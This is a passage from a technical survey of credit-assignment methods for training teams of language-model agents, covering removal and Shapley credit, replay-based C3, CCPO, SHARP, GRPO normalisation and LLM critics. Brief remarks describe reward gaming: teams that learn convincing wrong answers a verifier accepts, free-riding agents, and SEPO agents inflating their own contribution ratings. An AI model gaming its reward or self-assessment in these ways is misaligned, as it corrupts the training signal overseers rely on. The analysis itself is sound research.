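Larger teams make this worse. If the router selects at random among nine answers, the graded answer comes from another agent eight times out of nine. The average useful update for agent $i$ then shrinks to one ninth of the gradient of its own expected reward. The noise stays about the same, because a reward of 0 or 1 can't vary more in a large team than in a small one.

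In other cooperative problems the noise itself grows. Yang and Liu (2026), in *Descent-Guided Policy Gradient for Scalable Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, give the approximation

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat g_i) \approx \sigma_{\text{self}}^2 + (N-1)\,\sigma_{\text{others}}^2$$

for a team of $N$ agents, where $\hat g_i$ is agent $i$'s estimated gradient. The number of rollouts per update then has to grow in proportion to the team to keep the error constant. *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments* (2017) has a more extreme case, a toy game in which each agent chooses between two actions. The chance that an update points in the right direction falls exponentially with the number of agents, even though the variance of the updates also falls. So a low variance is no comfort if the useful signal shrinks faster.

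A removal signal reduces the noise by subtracting what the router would have delivered without agent $i$, as in the last column of the table. Using a random router, Ben-Gal and Tong measured the ratio of the noise in an estimated removal signal to the noise in the shared reward. For one of the trained roles, the ratio was 0.41 with three agents, 0.15 with six and 0.09 with nine. The advantage grows with team size because there is more random variation from other agents to subtract.

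### When estimating a contribution adds noise

The router's grade covers only one answer, so the training program has to estimate what the others would have earned. Ben-Gal and Tong start from a predictor's guess $\hat\mu_j$ for each answer. If the router selects that answer, the program corrects the guess by the actual error divided by the selection probability:

$$\hat g_j = \hat\mu_j + \frac{R - \hat\mu_j}{p_j}$$

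For an answer that the router does not select, the estimate is the guess. Dividing by $p_j$ makes the estimate right on average, since the program can measure the error only when the router selects the answer, which it does with probability $p_j$. But a single estimate can be far off. Suppose the guess is 0.6, the answer is wrong and the router had a 2 percent chance of selecting it. If the router does select it, the estimate is 0.6 − 0.6/0.02 = −29.4, while the true value is 0.

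The same thing happened in the measurements with a learned router. After 25 updates, this removal estimate was 1.9 times as noisy as the shared reward. After 150, when the router had become confident and gave most answers a low probability, it was 15.4 times as noisy. With the exact contributions, the ratios would have been 0.26 and 0.48, so the extra noise came from estimating the contributions, not from subtracting them.

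Ben-Gal and Tong then designed a hybrid signal that avoids the division. Its predictor needs no training and uses the share of the other answers to the same question that reach the same final number. The hybrid's noise was 0.66 times that of the shared reward early in training and 0.80 times later. It no longer gives an unbiased estimate of what an agent contributed, but it is still gradient-correct. A signal can therefore be good for training without accurately measuring each agent's contribution, and trying to measure that contribution accurately can make the signal worse for training.

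### Training three agents

To test whether less noise improves training, Ben-Gal and Tong trained three agents on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. Each agent was Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a three-billion-parameter model, with its own adapter and role prompt. Before training, the agents solved 51 to 61 percent of the test problems. Each agent wrote four answers per training problem, and training ran for 500 updates with seven random seeds.

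Shared reward raised the agents' average accuracy by 4.6 percentage points, the removal estimate by 3.4 and the hybrid signal by 3.3. The differences between the three were not statistically significant. Ben-Gal and Tong had committed to four predictions about training in advance, and all four failed. The main one was that the hybrid would beat the noisier removal estimate. After the first five seeds it appeared to, by 2.9 points (p = 0.007), but the lead disappeared after two more planned seeds. In one of those two runs, an agent trained on the hybrid signal fell to 22 percent accuracy as it increasingly left out the line with its final answer. This reversal is a reason for caution about the many comparisons in this field that rest on a single run per condition.

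One likely reason there was no difference is that, with three agents, the shared reward was only about 1.4 times as noisy as the hybrid.

### Training nine agents

The second test used nine agents, where the gap in noise is much larger. Three were untrained. The other six filled two roles, with three copies in each that started from the same weights. Within a role, one copy learned from the shared reward, one from winner-take-all, and one from a removal estimate that used the same agreement between answers as its predictor. The three copies trained on the same problems, selected answers and rewards, so a lucky or unlucky team affected all of them.

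The router selected at random, with every selection probability held at one ninth. This stopped the division from producing huge corrections and removed the bias of winner-take-all. All three signals therefore had the same average update and differed only in noise. Ben-Gal and Tong trained 21 teams for 500 updates each. They counted a copy as collapsed if it finished more than five percentage points below the untrained agent.

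| Learning rate | Shared reward: mean gain in points (collapsed) | Winner-take-all | Removal estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000005 | +0.3 (0 of 10) | +2.1 (0 of 10) | +4.6 (0 of 10) |
| 0.00001 | +2.8 (0 of 10) | +6.5 (0 of 10) | +4.9 (0 of 10) |
| 0.00002 | −11.7 (4 of 10) | +2.4 (1 of 10) | +8.3 (0 of 10) |
| 0.00004 | −45.2 (6 of 6) | −10.9 (3 of 6) | −7.5 (3 of 6) |
| 0.00008 | −58.4 (6 of 6) | −56.0 (6 of 6) | −49.7 (5 of 6) |

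The main test covered the three lowest learning rates, which were chosen beforehand. At those rates, the copy trained on the removal estimate beat the copy trained on the shared reward in 24 of 30 comparisons (p = 0.000075). The best learning rate for the removal estimate was twice the best rate for the shared reward. Theory predicts this, because noisier updates reduce the largest step that still improves the expected reward. With each signal at its own best rate, the removal estimate gained 5.5 points more, although the 95 percent interval runs from 0.1 to 20 points.

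The removal estimate beat winner-take-all in 21 of 30 comparisons, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.071), so the second planned prediction failed. However, the design favoured winner-take-all, because a random router removes winner-take-all's bias and leaves a signal with about a third of the shared reward's noise.

This is good evidence that noise from other agents can ruin training and that subtracting it helps. It is weaker evidence about teamwork, because the nine agents never read one another's answers and nobody would use a random router in a real product. The three-agent measurements showed that with a learned router, the same kind of estimate can become noisier than the shared reward.

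### How GRPO changes the result

Ben-Gal and Tong left GRPO's division by the standard deviation out of both tests. When they added it to their noise measurements, the hybrid signal went from 0.73 to 1.92 times as noisy as the shared reward, averaged over training. They had predicted this reversal. GRPO rescales each group of signals to a standard size, so a signal that varies little gets scaled back up. Groups in which all four rewards are equal probably add to the effect. The shared reward gives no update there, but the hybrid signal still differs slightly between answers, and GRPO scales those differences up to the standard size.

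In an earlier round of training with GRPO's normalisation, no other signal did measurably better than the shared reward. Those runs are inconclusive, because low numerical precision also erased many small updates to two of the three adapters. But most language-model teams are trained with GRPO, and no experiment here shows that a less noisy signal helps them.

*Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) explains the division as an automatic choice of step size, which can be useful in itself. Whether it also changes the direction of the update depends on the rewards. Subtracting the group's mean is harmless, even though the mean includes the output's own reward and so breaks the rule for baselines. As *GradAlign* (2026) shows, for a group of $k$ outputs

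$$r_j - \bar r = \Big(1 - \frac{1}{k}\Big)\big(r_j - \bar r_{-j}\big)$$

where $\bar r_{-j}$ is the mean of the other outputs' rewards, which is a valid baseline. The update is slightly too small but points the right way on average.

Dividing by the standard deviation also preserves the average direction for each problem if every reward is 0 or 1. The same algebra applies to a team when GRPO compares whole runs. With other rewards, the division can change the direction. *GradAlign* gives an example with three equally likely answers worth 0, 1 and 3. Their average is 1.33, so training should lower the probability of the answer worth 1. With groups of two, GRPO uses only which answer scored higher, not by how much. The answer worth 1 scores higher than one alternative and lower than the other, so on average its probability stays the same. The true gradient is proportional to (−4, −1, 5), and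 GRPO's average update is proportional to (−2, 0, 2).

Many team rewards are not just 0 or 1. Jha and colleagues' reward also depended on length, and removal signals take many values. The distortion can also change a model's final behaviour. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025), the division pushed models that predict uncertain outcomes towards overconfidence, while GRPO without it gave approximately unbiased gradients. In *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026), the division also shifted the mix of answers that training converged to when the reward included a diversity bonus.

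### What a correct gradient does not guarantee

Ben-Gal and Tong call gradient-correctness a "minimal alignment property" of any signal that comes from a shared reward, because it removes the incentive to win selection at the team's expense. The property is minimal because the gradient is computed from the reward that the program measures, which may differ from what the developer wanted. If a verifier accepts wrong answers that sound convincing, a gradient-correct update teaches the team to write more of them. It also doesn't protect qualities that don't affect the score, such as whether the agents' messages are honest or readable.

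A gradient can also be correct when some agents contribute nothing. An agent whose output never changes the result has an average update of zero, so training does not make it more useful. Zhang lists free-riding among the problems that Liu and colleagues' shared-reward method does not directly address.

The guarantee also applies only on-policy, to runs that the current policies produced. When a program makes several updates from one batch, PPO's ratio for an agent's tokens accounts for changes in that agent's policy but not in its teammates' policies. The guarantee is also about an average, so a single update can still reinforce a bad plan, as in the shirt example. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Trace Is the State*, avoid giving every message in a run the same score by replaying the run with alternative messages, which requires more generation.

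Even perfect gradients can lead to a poor result. In a game from *Learning to Cooperate via Policy Search* (Peshkin, Kim and colleagues, 2000), the first agent chooses between a safe branch, which always gives the team a reward of 5, and a risky one, which gives 10 if both agents then choose the same action and -10 if they don't. While the second agent still acts at random, the risky branch averages 0, so the first agent learns to choose the safe one. The second agent's choices then no longer affect the reward, so it has no reason to become predictable. At that point, neither agent can improve the result by changing alone.

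In Peshkin and colleagues' experiments, the agents usually moved toward this trap at first, but all ten runs eventually came close to 10. The first agent's probability of taking the risky branch never reached zero, so the second agent kept getting a weak signal to settle on one action. Their simulated football team did less well. In informal tests against larger opposing teams, the agents learned to rush to the front of their own goal and mostly stayed there.

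## Measuring each agent's contribution by replaying or removing it

A shared reward is correct on average, but the part assigned to each agent also reflects its teammates' luck. Counterfactual credit tries to separate an agent's contribution from that luck by estimating how the result would have changed if one agent or message had been different or absent. This takes fairly little computation with a router, because the other agents' answers already exist. When agents read one another's messages, changing one message can change everything that follows, so the training program has to predict the alternative outcome or run the team again.

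### Three older measures of contribution

In 1999 Wolpert and Tumer, in *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence*, looked for private rewards that would lead the members of a large system to serve the whole. Their difference reward compares the actual result with the result if agent $i$ had taken some fixed default action:

$$D_i = G(\mathbf{a}) - G(\mathbf{a}_{-i}, c_i)$$

Here $G$ is the team's reward, $\mathbf{a}$ is the actions of all agents, $\mathbf{a}_{-i}$ is the actions of all agents except $i$, and $c_i$ is the default action, such as doing nothing. $D_i$ is called the Wonderful Life utility, after the film in which a man sees what his town would have been like without him. Agent $i$ can't affect the subtracted term, so any change in its action that raises $D_i$ raises the team's reward by the same amount. *Improving Search Algorithms by Using Intelligent Coordinates* notes that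 this holds for any default the designer picks.

COMA, the method of *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients* (2017), replaces the default action with the agent's own average behaviour:

$$A_i(\mathbf{h}, \mathbf{a}) = Q(\mathbf{h}, \mathbf{a}) - \sum_{a'} \pi_i(a' \mid h_i)\, Q\big(\mathbf{h}, (a', \mathbf{a}_{-i})\big)$$

$Q$ is a central critic's estimate of the reward the team will earn. The sum covers every action agent $i$ could have taken, with the other agents' actions held fixed. If an agent chooses between two moves with equal probability, and the critic values them at 0.9 and 0.5, the baseline is 0.7 and the moves receive +0.2 and −0.2. Amato explains that one critic can serve the whole team because it takes the agent's identity as an input. COMA did well in battles from the video game StarCraft, where each unit has a short list of possible moves. A language model's move is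 a whole message, and there are too many possible messages for any program to list.

The Shapley value comes from the theory of cooperative games. If $v(S)$ is the score of a group $S$ drawn from $n$ agents, the Shapley value of agent $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n - |S| - 1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

where $N$ is the full team. The fraction is the probability that exactly the agents in $S$ have already joined when agent $i$ does, if the agents join in random order. The Shapley value is therefore the average amount by which the score rises when agent $i$ joins. If an empty team scores 0, the agents' values add up to the full team's score. Calculating them exactly means scoring every possible group, and a team of ten has 1,024.

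### Why one number per agent is not enough

Suppose a solver working alone answers 40 percent of questions correctly, a planner working alone answers none, and the two together answer 80 percent. The solver adds 0.4 if it joins first and 0.8 if it joins after the planner, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.6. The planner adds 0 if it joins first and 0.4 if it joins after the solver, so its Shapley value is 0.2. Leave-one-out credit, a simpler measure, is the full team's score minus the score without the agent.

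| Measure | Solver | Planner | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score when working alone | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Leave-one-out credit | 0.8 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| Shapley value | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

The leave-one-out credits add up to 1.2, although the team scored only 0.8. Half of the team's score depends on both agents being present, and each agent receives credit for all of that half. Leave-one-out credit can also be too low. If two workers find the same fact and either report would be enough, removing either worker changes nothing, so both get 0. Shapley values would split the credit equally between them.

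Shapley values have the right total for the full team but not for smaller groups, since the solver alone scores 0.4 and not 0.6. Ben-Gal and Tong proved that no other set of fixed numbers can fix this once agents interact. To match the score of every group, the solver's number would have to be 0.4 and the planner's 0, because each agent is also a group of one. The pair would then have to score 0.4, but it scores 0.8. Fixed numbers work only if each agent adds the same amount whoever else is present. Otherwise the contribution has to depend on the group $S$ that is already there:

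$$\Delta_{i \mid S} = v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)$$

The planner adds 0 by itself and 0.4 alongside the solver. Ben-Gal and Tong also proved that these differences are the only contributions that add up correctly whatever order the agents join in. The Shapley value is one average of these differences.

The training update depends on how one plan compares with the other plans the planner might have written, so the totals matter less. A constant shift in the planner's credit acts as a baseline, and the average update is the same whether the credit centres on 0.2, 0.4 or 0.8.

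The program can score a smaller group by deleting the absent agents or by averaging over what they would normally write. Ben-Gal and Tong showed that averaging makes all these contributions gradient-correct when the agents act in parallel. With deletion, only leave-one-out credit has that guarantee, because a smaller group is a different system, and an agent can get better at working alone without helping the team. A Shapley value computed by deleting agents can therefore divide the whole score among them and still train them in the wrong direction.

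### Replaying a run with a different message

C3, the method of Chen and colleagues, compares the messages an agent might have written by trying them out:

1. The team runs normally, and the program records every message and every prompt.
2. At a point where an agent was about to write, the same agent writes $n$ alternative messages from the recorded prompt.
3. For each alternative, the program resets the team to that point, inserts the message and lets the later agents continue to the final reward. It does this $c$ times and averages the rewards to get $\hat{Q}_j$.
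4. The program subtracts the average for the other alternatives, which gives the advantage

$$\hat{A}_j = \hat{Q}_j - \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{k \neq j} \hat{Q}_k$$

C3 then uses the advantage in PPO's clipped update. It needs no critic and no separate reward for each role. Unlike AT-GRPO, it continues from every alternative message, so a message can earn credit for helping several turns later.

In the earlier shirt example, the solver succeeded after 80 percent of good plans and 30 percent of bad ones. If the program runs one continuation from a good plan and one from a bad plan, the good plan scores higher only 56 percent of the time, and most of the remaining cases are ties. With four continuations from each, the good plan scores higher 89 percent of the time.

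Replay is exact only if the trace (the recorded text of the run) holds the whole state of the system, which means that restoring the trace gives the same probabilities for everything that follows as restoring the true state. Chen and colleagues met this condition by building every prompt from the task, earlier messages and fixed templates, all of which were in the trace. When the condition holds, C3's advantage is correct on average and its only error is sampling noise.

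### How reliable the replayed credit is

The noise arises because the later agents may be lucky or unlucky. Suppose the reward varies by $\sigma^2$ between continuations of the same message. An average over $c$ continuations then has variance $\sigma^2/c$, and subtracting the average of the other $n-1$ alternatives adds $\sigma^2/((n-1)c)$. Together these give

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat{A}_j) = \frac{\sigma^2}{c}\Big(1 + \frac{1}{n-1}\Big)$$

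If the reward is 1 half the time and 0 otherwise, $\sigma^2$ is 0.25. Two alternatives with four continuations each then give a standard error of about 0.35, which is large for a quantity between −1 and 1. If the total number of continuations, $nc$, is fixed, the noise is lowest with two alternatives, but this allows only one comparison.

The formula contains no term for the number of agents. Chen and colleagues tested it on six workflows with 2 to 10 decision points (places where an agent writes a message), and the measured variance was always within 10 percent of the prediction.

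Longer chains are still harder to train this way, because the differences between messages shrink. Chen and colleagues split each message's continuations into two halves and checked whether the two halves produced the same ranking of the alternative messages, using a rank correlation where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. For the first agent in the chain, the correlation was 0.64 with two agents, 0.16 with three and 0.01 with ten. A two-agent team that took four turns reached 0.46, so extra turns alone do not explain the drop.

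In the ten-agent chain, the first agent only restates the problem, and its alternative messages differed very little in value. The noise was also about twice as large as in the two-agent chain, because the final reward varied more between continuations. The number of agents can therefore still matter through $\sigma^2$. Based on the measured variances, the ten-agent chain would need roughly a hundred continuations per alternative to be as reliable as the two-agent chain was with two. The extra precision might not help training much, because improving the opening message gains little if later agents repair a poor one or never rely on it.

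Chen and colleagues also compared C3 with an older method, training a critic to predict each message's value. Their reference was the average of 16 fresh continuations per alternative, at decision points the critic had not seen in training. C3, with 4 continuations per alternative, had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the reference, and the critic had 0.29. Two independent sets of 16 continuations correlated with each other at only 0.73, so C3's score was close to the highest that could be expected. The critic still scored lower than C3 when given four times as much data. However, it was a small model that initially learned from only 400 decision points, so a larger one might do better. A critic also needs no continuations after training.

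### What replay adds in training

Chen and colleagues then trained a reasoner, which writes a plan, and an actor, which solves the problem, both based on Qwen3-4B. Every method could produce eight final answers per problem. MAGRPO, which gives both agents the same team advantage, used eight separate runs. In C3, the reasoner wrote two plans and the actor wrote four solutions for each. C3 measures the value of each plan by the average reward of its four solutions. It trains the actor by comparing those four solutions with one another, so the actor is not penalized for a bad plan.

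On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, the C3 team scored 82.8 percent and the MAGRPO team 74.5 percent. The gain of 8.28 points is an average over five training runs per method, with a 95 percent interval from 7.5 to 9.1. The differences on the other three benchmarks were not statistically significant, though on two of them the model was already near the maximum score before training.

Much of the gain seems to depend on a tight length limit of 512 tokens per message. In a second experiment with a limit of 2,048 tokens, the untrained team scored 88.5 percent on MATH500. C3 raised this to 89.5 percent, and MAGRPO reached 89.0 percent before its training broke down and its score fell to 1.9 percent. The untrained team with the 2,048-token limit thus did better than the C3 team with the 512-token limit, so C3 may mainly have taught the agents to finish within 512 tokens. On AMC23, another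 set of competition problems, C3 kept a clearer lead of 81.1 to 76.9 percent. The second experiment trained only one model per method, so it gives little evidence of how often MAGRPO would break down.

### Removing an agent

A cheaper counterfactual is to leave an agent out. Li, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Collaboration*, apply this to a thinker, which writes out reasoning, and a solver, which reads it and answers. In their method, CCPO, the team attempts each problem four times, and the solver also answers four times without seeing any reasoning. The thinker's credit for attempt $j$ is

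$$\Delta^{(j)} = R_{\text{team}}^{(j)} - R_{\text{solver alone}}^{(j)}$$

If the solver would have been right even without the thinker, the thinker gets 0, whereas a shared reward would give it full credit. Removing the solver would leave no answer to grade, so the solver's reward combines the team's score with the solver's score when working alone. The team's score gets more weight if the thinker has usually helped.

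The solver's solo answers do not depend on the thinker's text, so subtracting their score as a baseline leaves the thinker's credit gradient-correct. Li and colleagues show that this can reduce noise compared with no baseline. But GRPO already subtracts the average reward for each problem. With the scores in the example above, the variance is 0.16 for the team's reward and 0.24 for the solver's solo reward. The two are independent for a given problem, so their difference has a variance of 0.40. Subtracting the solver's average solo score would avoid the extra noise, but that average is the same for all four attempts, so GRPO would cancel it out. This casts doubt on noise reduction as an explanation for CCPO's gains under GRPO.

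CCPO had mixed results against shared reward. Under GRPO, it did better in 13 of 18 comparisons across four models and five mathematics benchmarks. On MATH500, it scored 1.0 to 2.2 points higher with every model. On AMC23, which has only 40 problems, it scored 10 to 15 points higher with three models and 12.5 points lower with the fourth. With a different optimiser and a 7-billion-parameter model, CCPO scored 84.4 percent on MATH500, against 87.0 percent for shared reward. Li and colleagues ran each condition once and gave CCPO more computation than the baseline. When they removed the thinker after training, accuracy on MATH500 fell by 1.4 to 4.6 points, so the solvers did use its reasoning, though not heavily.

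Chen and colleagues object that removal measures the wrong thing. Without the thinker's message, the solver reads a prompt unlike those in normal runs. The comparison then measures the value of having the thinker there at all, when training needs to know whether this message was better than the thinker's other possible messages. They call the difference a bias, $B$, and prove that

$$|B| \leq \mathrm{osc}(V) \cdot \mathrm{TV}(P_{\text{present}}, P_{\text{removed}})$$

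$V$ is the expected reward given what a later agent reads, and $\mathrm{osc}(V)$ is the gap between its highest and lowest values. $\mathrm{TV}$ measures how much removal changes the distribution of what that agent reads, from 0 for no change to 1 for no overlap. More rollouts do not reduce $B$, but $B$ is zero if no later agent reads the message.

The bias is harmless when training compares messages from the same point. Suppose two equally likely plans lead to success 90 and 70 percent of the time, and the solver succeeds 40 percent of the time without a plan. Removal gives the plans credits of 0.5 and 0.3, while their true advantages are +0.1 and −0.1. Both credits are too high by 0.4, so the better plan still leads by 0.2. The bias matters when credits are compared between agents or between points in a run, because its size can differ between them.

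Chen and colleagues measured the shift in practice by removing the first agent of a three-agent team on 150 questions. They looked closely at 52 questions where the message strongly influenced the final answer and the alternative messages differed in value. The shift on these questions averaged only +0.02 because positive and negative shifts mostly cancelled out, but its average absolute size was 0.20. Removal credit could therefore mislead about an individual run even if it looked reasonable on average.

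### Removal credit for a planner and its workers

*Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) extends removal to a planner that assigns subtasks to several workers, which can search the web or run code. One Qwen3-8B model plays every role. In the method, SHARP, agent $m$ receives the reward

$$0.9\,R_{\text{team}} + 0.9\,C_m + 0.1\,T_m$$

where $C_m$ is the agent's individual credit and $T_m$ scores whether its tool calls were valid. The "S" in SHARP stands for "Shapley-based", but a worker's credit is in fact leave-one-out. The program masks the worker's report, generates a new final answer and subtracts its score from the original one. This avoids scoring every possible group of workers, but two workers with the same useful report can both get 0.

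The planner's credit is proportional to the average of its workers' credits, after the program sets negative credits to 0. The planner therefore earns more when a worker's help was decisive than when the planner could have reached the same correct answer alone. It loses no individual credit for ordering work that does harm, although it does lose the team reward. Because this individual credit depends on the planner's own output, it is not a baseline, and training no longer follows the gradient of the team's reward alone.

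SHARP averaged 32.6 percent on four question-answering benchmarks, compared with 30.8 percent for MATPO, a similar planner-worker system that uses only the team's score. Most of the gain came from MuSiQue, whose questions require combining several facts. Accuracy there was 47.0 percent with MATPO, 47.6 percent with individual credit for the planner only, 48.0 percent with credit for the workers only and 50.8 percent with both. The test had only 200 questions, so the smaller differences amount to one or two questions.

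*Who Deserves the Reward?* also reports how often a worker changed the result. During training, the share of worker calls that turned a wrong answer into a right one rose from 11.0 to 13.0 percent, and the share that did the reverse fell from 5.5 to 4.4 percent. About 83 percent of calls still made no difference to the score after training.

In one of the harmful calls, the worker was asked which party held the governorship of Virginia in 1781 and correctly reported that formal parties did not yet exist. Without that report, the planner answered "Democratic-Republican", which the benchmark accepted, so the worker received negative credit for an accurate answer. Better credit assignment would not have helped, because the credit correctly reflected the worker's effect on a faulty score.

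### Costs and limits

Counterfactual runs take extra computation, though not always more than the alternatives. In SHARP, calculating credit for every worker raised the time per training batch from 684 to 1,345 seconds, but the trained team used about 9 percent fewer tokens per question. C3 can use less computation than ordinary training because it reuses the text before each decision point. In the two-agent team, C3 generates 10 messages (two plans and eight solutions), while eight separate runs need 16. With the longer length limit, C3 used 37 percent fewer training tokens than MAPPO, a method with a central critic.

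If a program divides a fixed budget of $B$ alternatives evenly among $K$ decision points, each point gets $B/K$, so longer chains of agents get fewer alternatives per point. With a budget of eight and five decision points, some points would get only one alternative and have nothing to compare it with. A ten-agent chain would need 40 alternatives to keep four at every point, and each alternative needs at least one continuation. If the reward came from a judge instead of an answer key, the judge's inconsistency would add to $\sigma^2$ and require even more continuations.

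Exact replay also requires a system that the program can restore. The trace must include tool results, stored memories and decisions about who acts next. If a component is random, the program can sample from it again, which adds noise but no bias. But restoring the text does not reverse changes to a website between runs or an agent's edits to a database, and Chen and colleagues give no guarantee for such cases. Their experiments used only mathematics problems. To replay a team that edits live files or books travel, the program would need a copy of the environment that it could reset before every continuation.

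## Language models as judges of who deserves credit

Replay takes a lot of compute and is not always possible, but a person can often find the mistake in a failed run by reading the transcript. In the shirt example, the line "subtract 10 from 25" shows that the plan is bad, even in the attempt where the solver corrected it. A language-model critic is a language model that reads transcripts in this way and assigns credit or blame to each agent. Its verdict is still a guess about cause and effect, but it starts with general knowledge about arithmetic, cooking or football, whereas a numerical critic has to learn from rewards alone. The numerical critic that Chen and colleagues trained ranked messages much less accurately than replay did.

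Researchers have used such verdicts in four main ways, and three of them train small game-playing networks, not language models.

| Design | What the critic receives | What it returns | How this reaches the update | What changes in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking | The task in words, and game states to compare | Which state is better for a given agent | A reward model fitted to the rankings rewards each agent | Small game-playing networks |
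| Scoring | The task, observations, actions and team rewards | A number for each agent at each step | The numbers replace the team reward | Small game-playing networks |
| Code | A description of the game and its state variables | A function that weights the agents | The function combines the agents' value estimates | Small game-playing networks |
| Written credit | The transcript of a run | A written assessment of each agent | Other model calls rewrite each agent's prompt | Prompts of language models, with frozen weights |

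### Rankings and scores

Ranking asks the least of the critic. A language model may have no good way to decide that a position is worth 0.62 to agent 2, but it can often tell which of two positions is better for that agent. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *QLLM*, describe an earlier method that learns a potential-based reward function from many queries to a language model. Such a function gives each state $s$ a score $\Phi_i(s)$ for agent $i$, and rewards the agent for the change in that score:

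$$F_i = \gamma\,\Phi_i(s') - \Phi_i(s)$$

where $s'$ is the next state and $\gamma$ sets how much later rewards count.

This form limits the damage from a bad critic. If the critic prefers each of two states half the time, their fitted scores are equal and moving between them gives no reward. Consistent mistakes do affect the scores, but with $\gamma = 1$ the changes over the rest of a run add up to the final score minus the current one. If all finished runs have the same final score, that sum depends only on the state before the agent acted, so it works as a baseline. Adding it to the team's reward then leaves the average update correct even if the critic is badly wrong, but this protection is lost if the program drops the team's reward.

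In *Leveraging Large Language Models for Effective and Explainable Multi-Agent Credit Assignment*, Nagpal, Dong and colleagues (2025) train agents on scores from a language-model critic instead of the team's reward. In their method, LLM-MCA, the prompt explains the rules and goal of a game and warns of common failures, such as too few agents turning up for a job that needs two. The critic then reads a batch of runs, including the team's reward, and returns a score for each agent at each step, with an explanation. A short program extracts and normalises the scores, and the agents' networks learn to maximise them.

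Nagpal and colleagues report that LLM-MCA far outperformed established methods in a food-gathering game, a simulated robot warehouse and a space-assembly game. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of credit assignment, because the critic knows the goal from its prompt and can reward intermediate steps. They acknowledge that this gives LLM-MCA an immediate advantage over methods that learn only from the game's rare rewards.

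They also found that the critic often assigned credit according to an implicit plan for who should do what. An agent that departed from the plan lost much of its credit, which made training unstable. Suppose two robots could each fetch either of two crates equally well. If the critic's plan sends robot 1 left, the critic will penalise it for going right, although the team loses nothing. An extended version, LLM-TACA, can tell each agent its assigned task during training and then gradually withdraw this information. The agents' actions then match the critic's plan more often, which is an improvement only if the plan is good.

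### A credit function written as code

QLLM, the method of Li, Jiang and colleagues, uses language models only to write the credit function. Each agent has a small network that estimates the value $Q_i$ of its own action, and a function combines the estimates into a value for the team:

$$Q_{\text{tot}} = \sum_i w_i(s)\,Q_i + b(s)$$

Older methods train another network to choose the weights $w_i$. In QLLM, one language model writes several candidate functions as code, the program runs each on sample data and sends back any error messages, and a second language model reads the working candidates and picks one. The agents then learn by reducing the squared gap between $Q_{\text{tot}}$ and a target $y$ based on the reward. For agent $i$'s weights $\theta_i$, the gradient is

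$$\nabla_{\theta_i}(y - Q_{\text{tot}})^2 = -2\,(y - Q_{\text{tot}})\;w_i(s)\,\nabla_{\theta_i} Q_i$$

so $w_i$ determines how strongly agent $i$ learns from the team's error.

One function, written for a football exercise, gives most of the weight to a player who has the ball near the goal. If the ball is 0.3 units from the goal and the three teammates are each 0.5 units away, the player with the ball gets about 99.5 percent of the weight. A reader can examine this rule and object that it neglects a teammate who draws a defender away. The same fault would be much harder to spot in a trained network.

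Neither of QLLM's checks would catch it. The first establishes only that the code runs. In the other, a second model chooses by reading the code, without measuring results. The function then stays fixed, so training cannot correct it. Li, Jiang and colleagues nevertheless report better results than established methods on four sets of games, including a task with 15 and then 25 agents. These games suit the approach because their state lists positions and who has the ball, whereas a conversation between language models has no such variables.

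### Written credit for each agent

In *LangMARL*, Yao, Da and colleagues (2026) assign credit to language-model agents in words. After each run, a critic reads the whole transcript and describes how each agent's actions helped or harmed the result. A second model call turns each description into suggested changes to that agent's prompt, a third merges the suggestions from several runs, and a fourth rewrites the prompt. The suggestions are a kind of textual gradient, but the method computes no numerical gradient and never changes the models' weights.

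After five rounds, LangMARL had the highest average score on every task that Yao and colleagues tried. Its margins were small on the text tasks, which used GPT-3.5-turbo. It scored 56.0 percent on MATH against 53.8 for the next best method, and 60.2 against 59.1 on HotPotQA, a question-answering test. The margins were larger in some games. When 20 agents, each controlling a piston, had to work together to push a ball, LangMARL's mean reward was 22.9 against 14.3.

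Yao and colleagues also replaced the individual credit with the same global feedback for all the agents. Performance fell in both the piston game and a cooking game, so individual feedback was useful, but this doesn't show that the critic blamed the right agents. In a coding task, two agents that started with the same role became an implementer and a reviewer over five rounds. Giving them different feedback might have started such a split even if the critic blamed the wrong agent.

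### Agents that grade themselves and each other

A separate critic isn't strictly necessary. Li and colleagues, who designed CCPO, also propose SEPO (Self-Evaluated Credit for Policy Optimization), which trains the weights of a thinker and a solver. Each agent rates its own contribution and its partner's on a fixed scale. The program averages the two ratings of each agent and converts them into a share of the total. An external verifier checks the final answer, and agent $i$ receives

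$$r_i = \begin{cases} +1 + 0.2\,b_i & \text{if the answer is correct} \\ -1 - 0.2\,b_i & \text{if it is wrong} \end{cases}$$

where $b_i$ is the agent's share, optionally minus its average share over the attempts at that problem. A high share thus means more credit after a success and more blame after a failure. Since $b_i$ always lies between −1 and 1, a success earns at least 0.8 and a failure at most −0.8. No rating, however self-serving, can make a failure pay better than a success.

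Normalisation weakens this safeguard. Suppose all four attempts at an easy problem succeed, and the thinker's shares are 0.75, 0.75, 0.25 and 0.25. After the average is subtracted, its rewards are 1.05, 1.05, 0.95 and 0.95, which GRPO converts to advantages of +1, +1, −1 and −1. These are as large as the advantages for success and failure in the shirt example, even though every answer here was correct. When all attempts succeed, the ratings alone determine the update. If the agents are also trained on the text in which they write their ratings, an agent may inflate its own, and its partner's opinion is the main check on this.

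Li and colleagues tested SEPO with GSPO, a relative of GRPO that also normalises rewards within a group. They compared SEPO with shared reward on five mathematics benchmarks, using two single-model teams and one mixed team. SEPO did better in 6 of the 15 comparisons, tied in 6 and did worse in 3. Its largest gain was 10 percentage points on AMC23, or four problems. Each result comes from a single training run, so the results give little reason to prefer SEPO. Li and colleagues claim no theoretical guarantee and warn that the ratings can be "noisy or exploitable".

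### A judge that chooses what to measure

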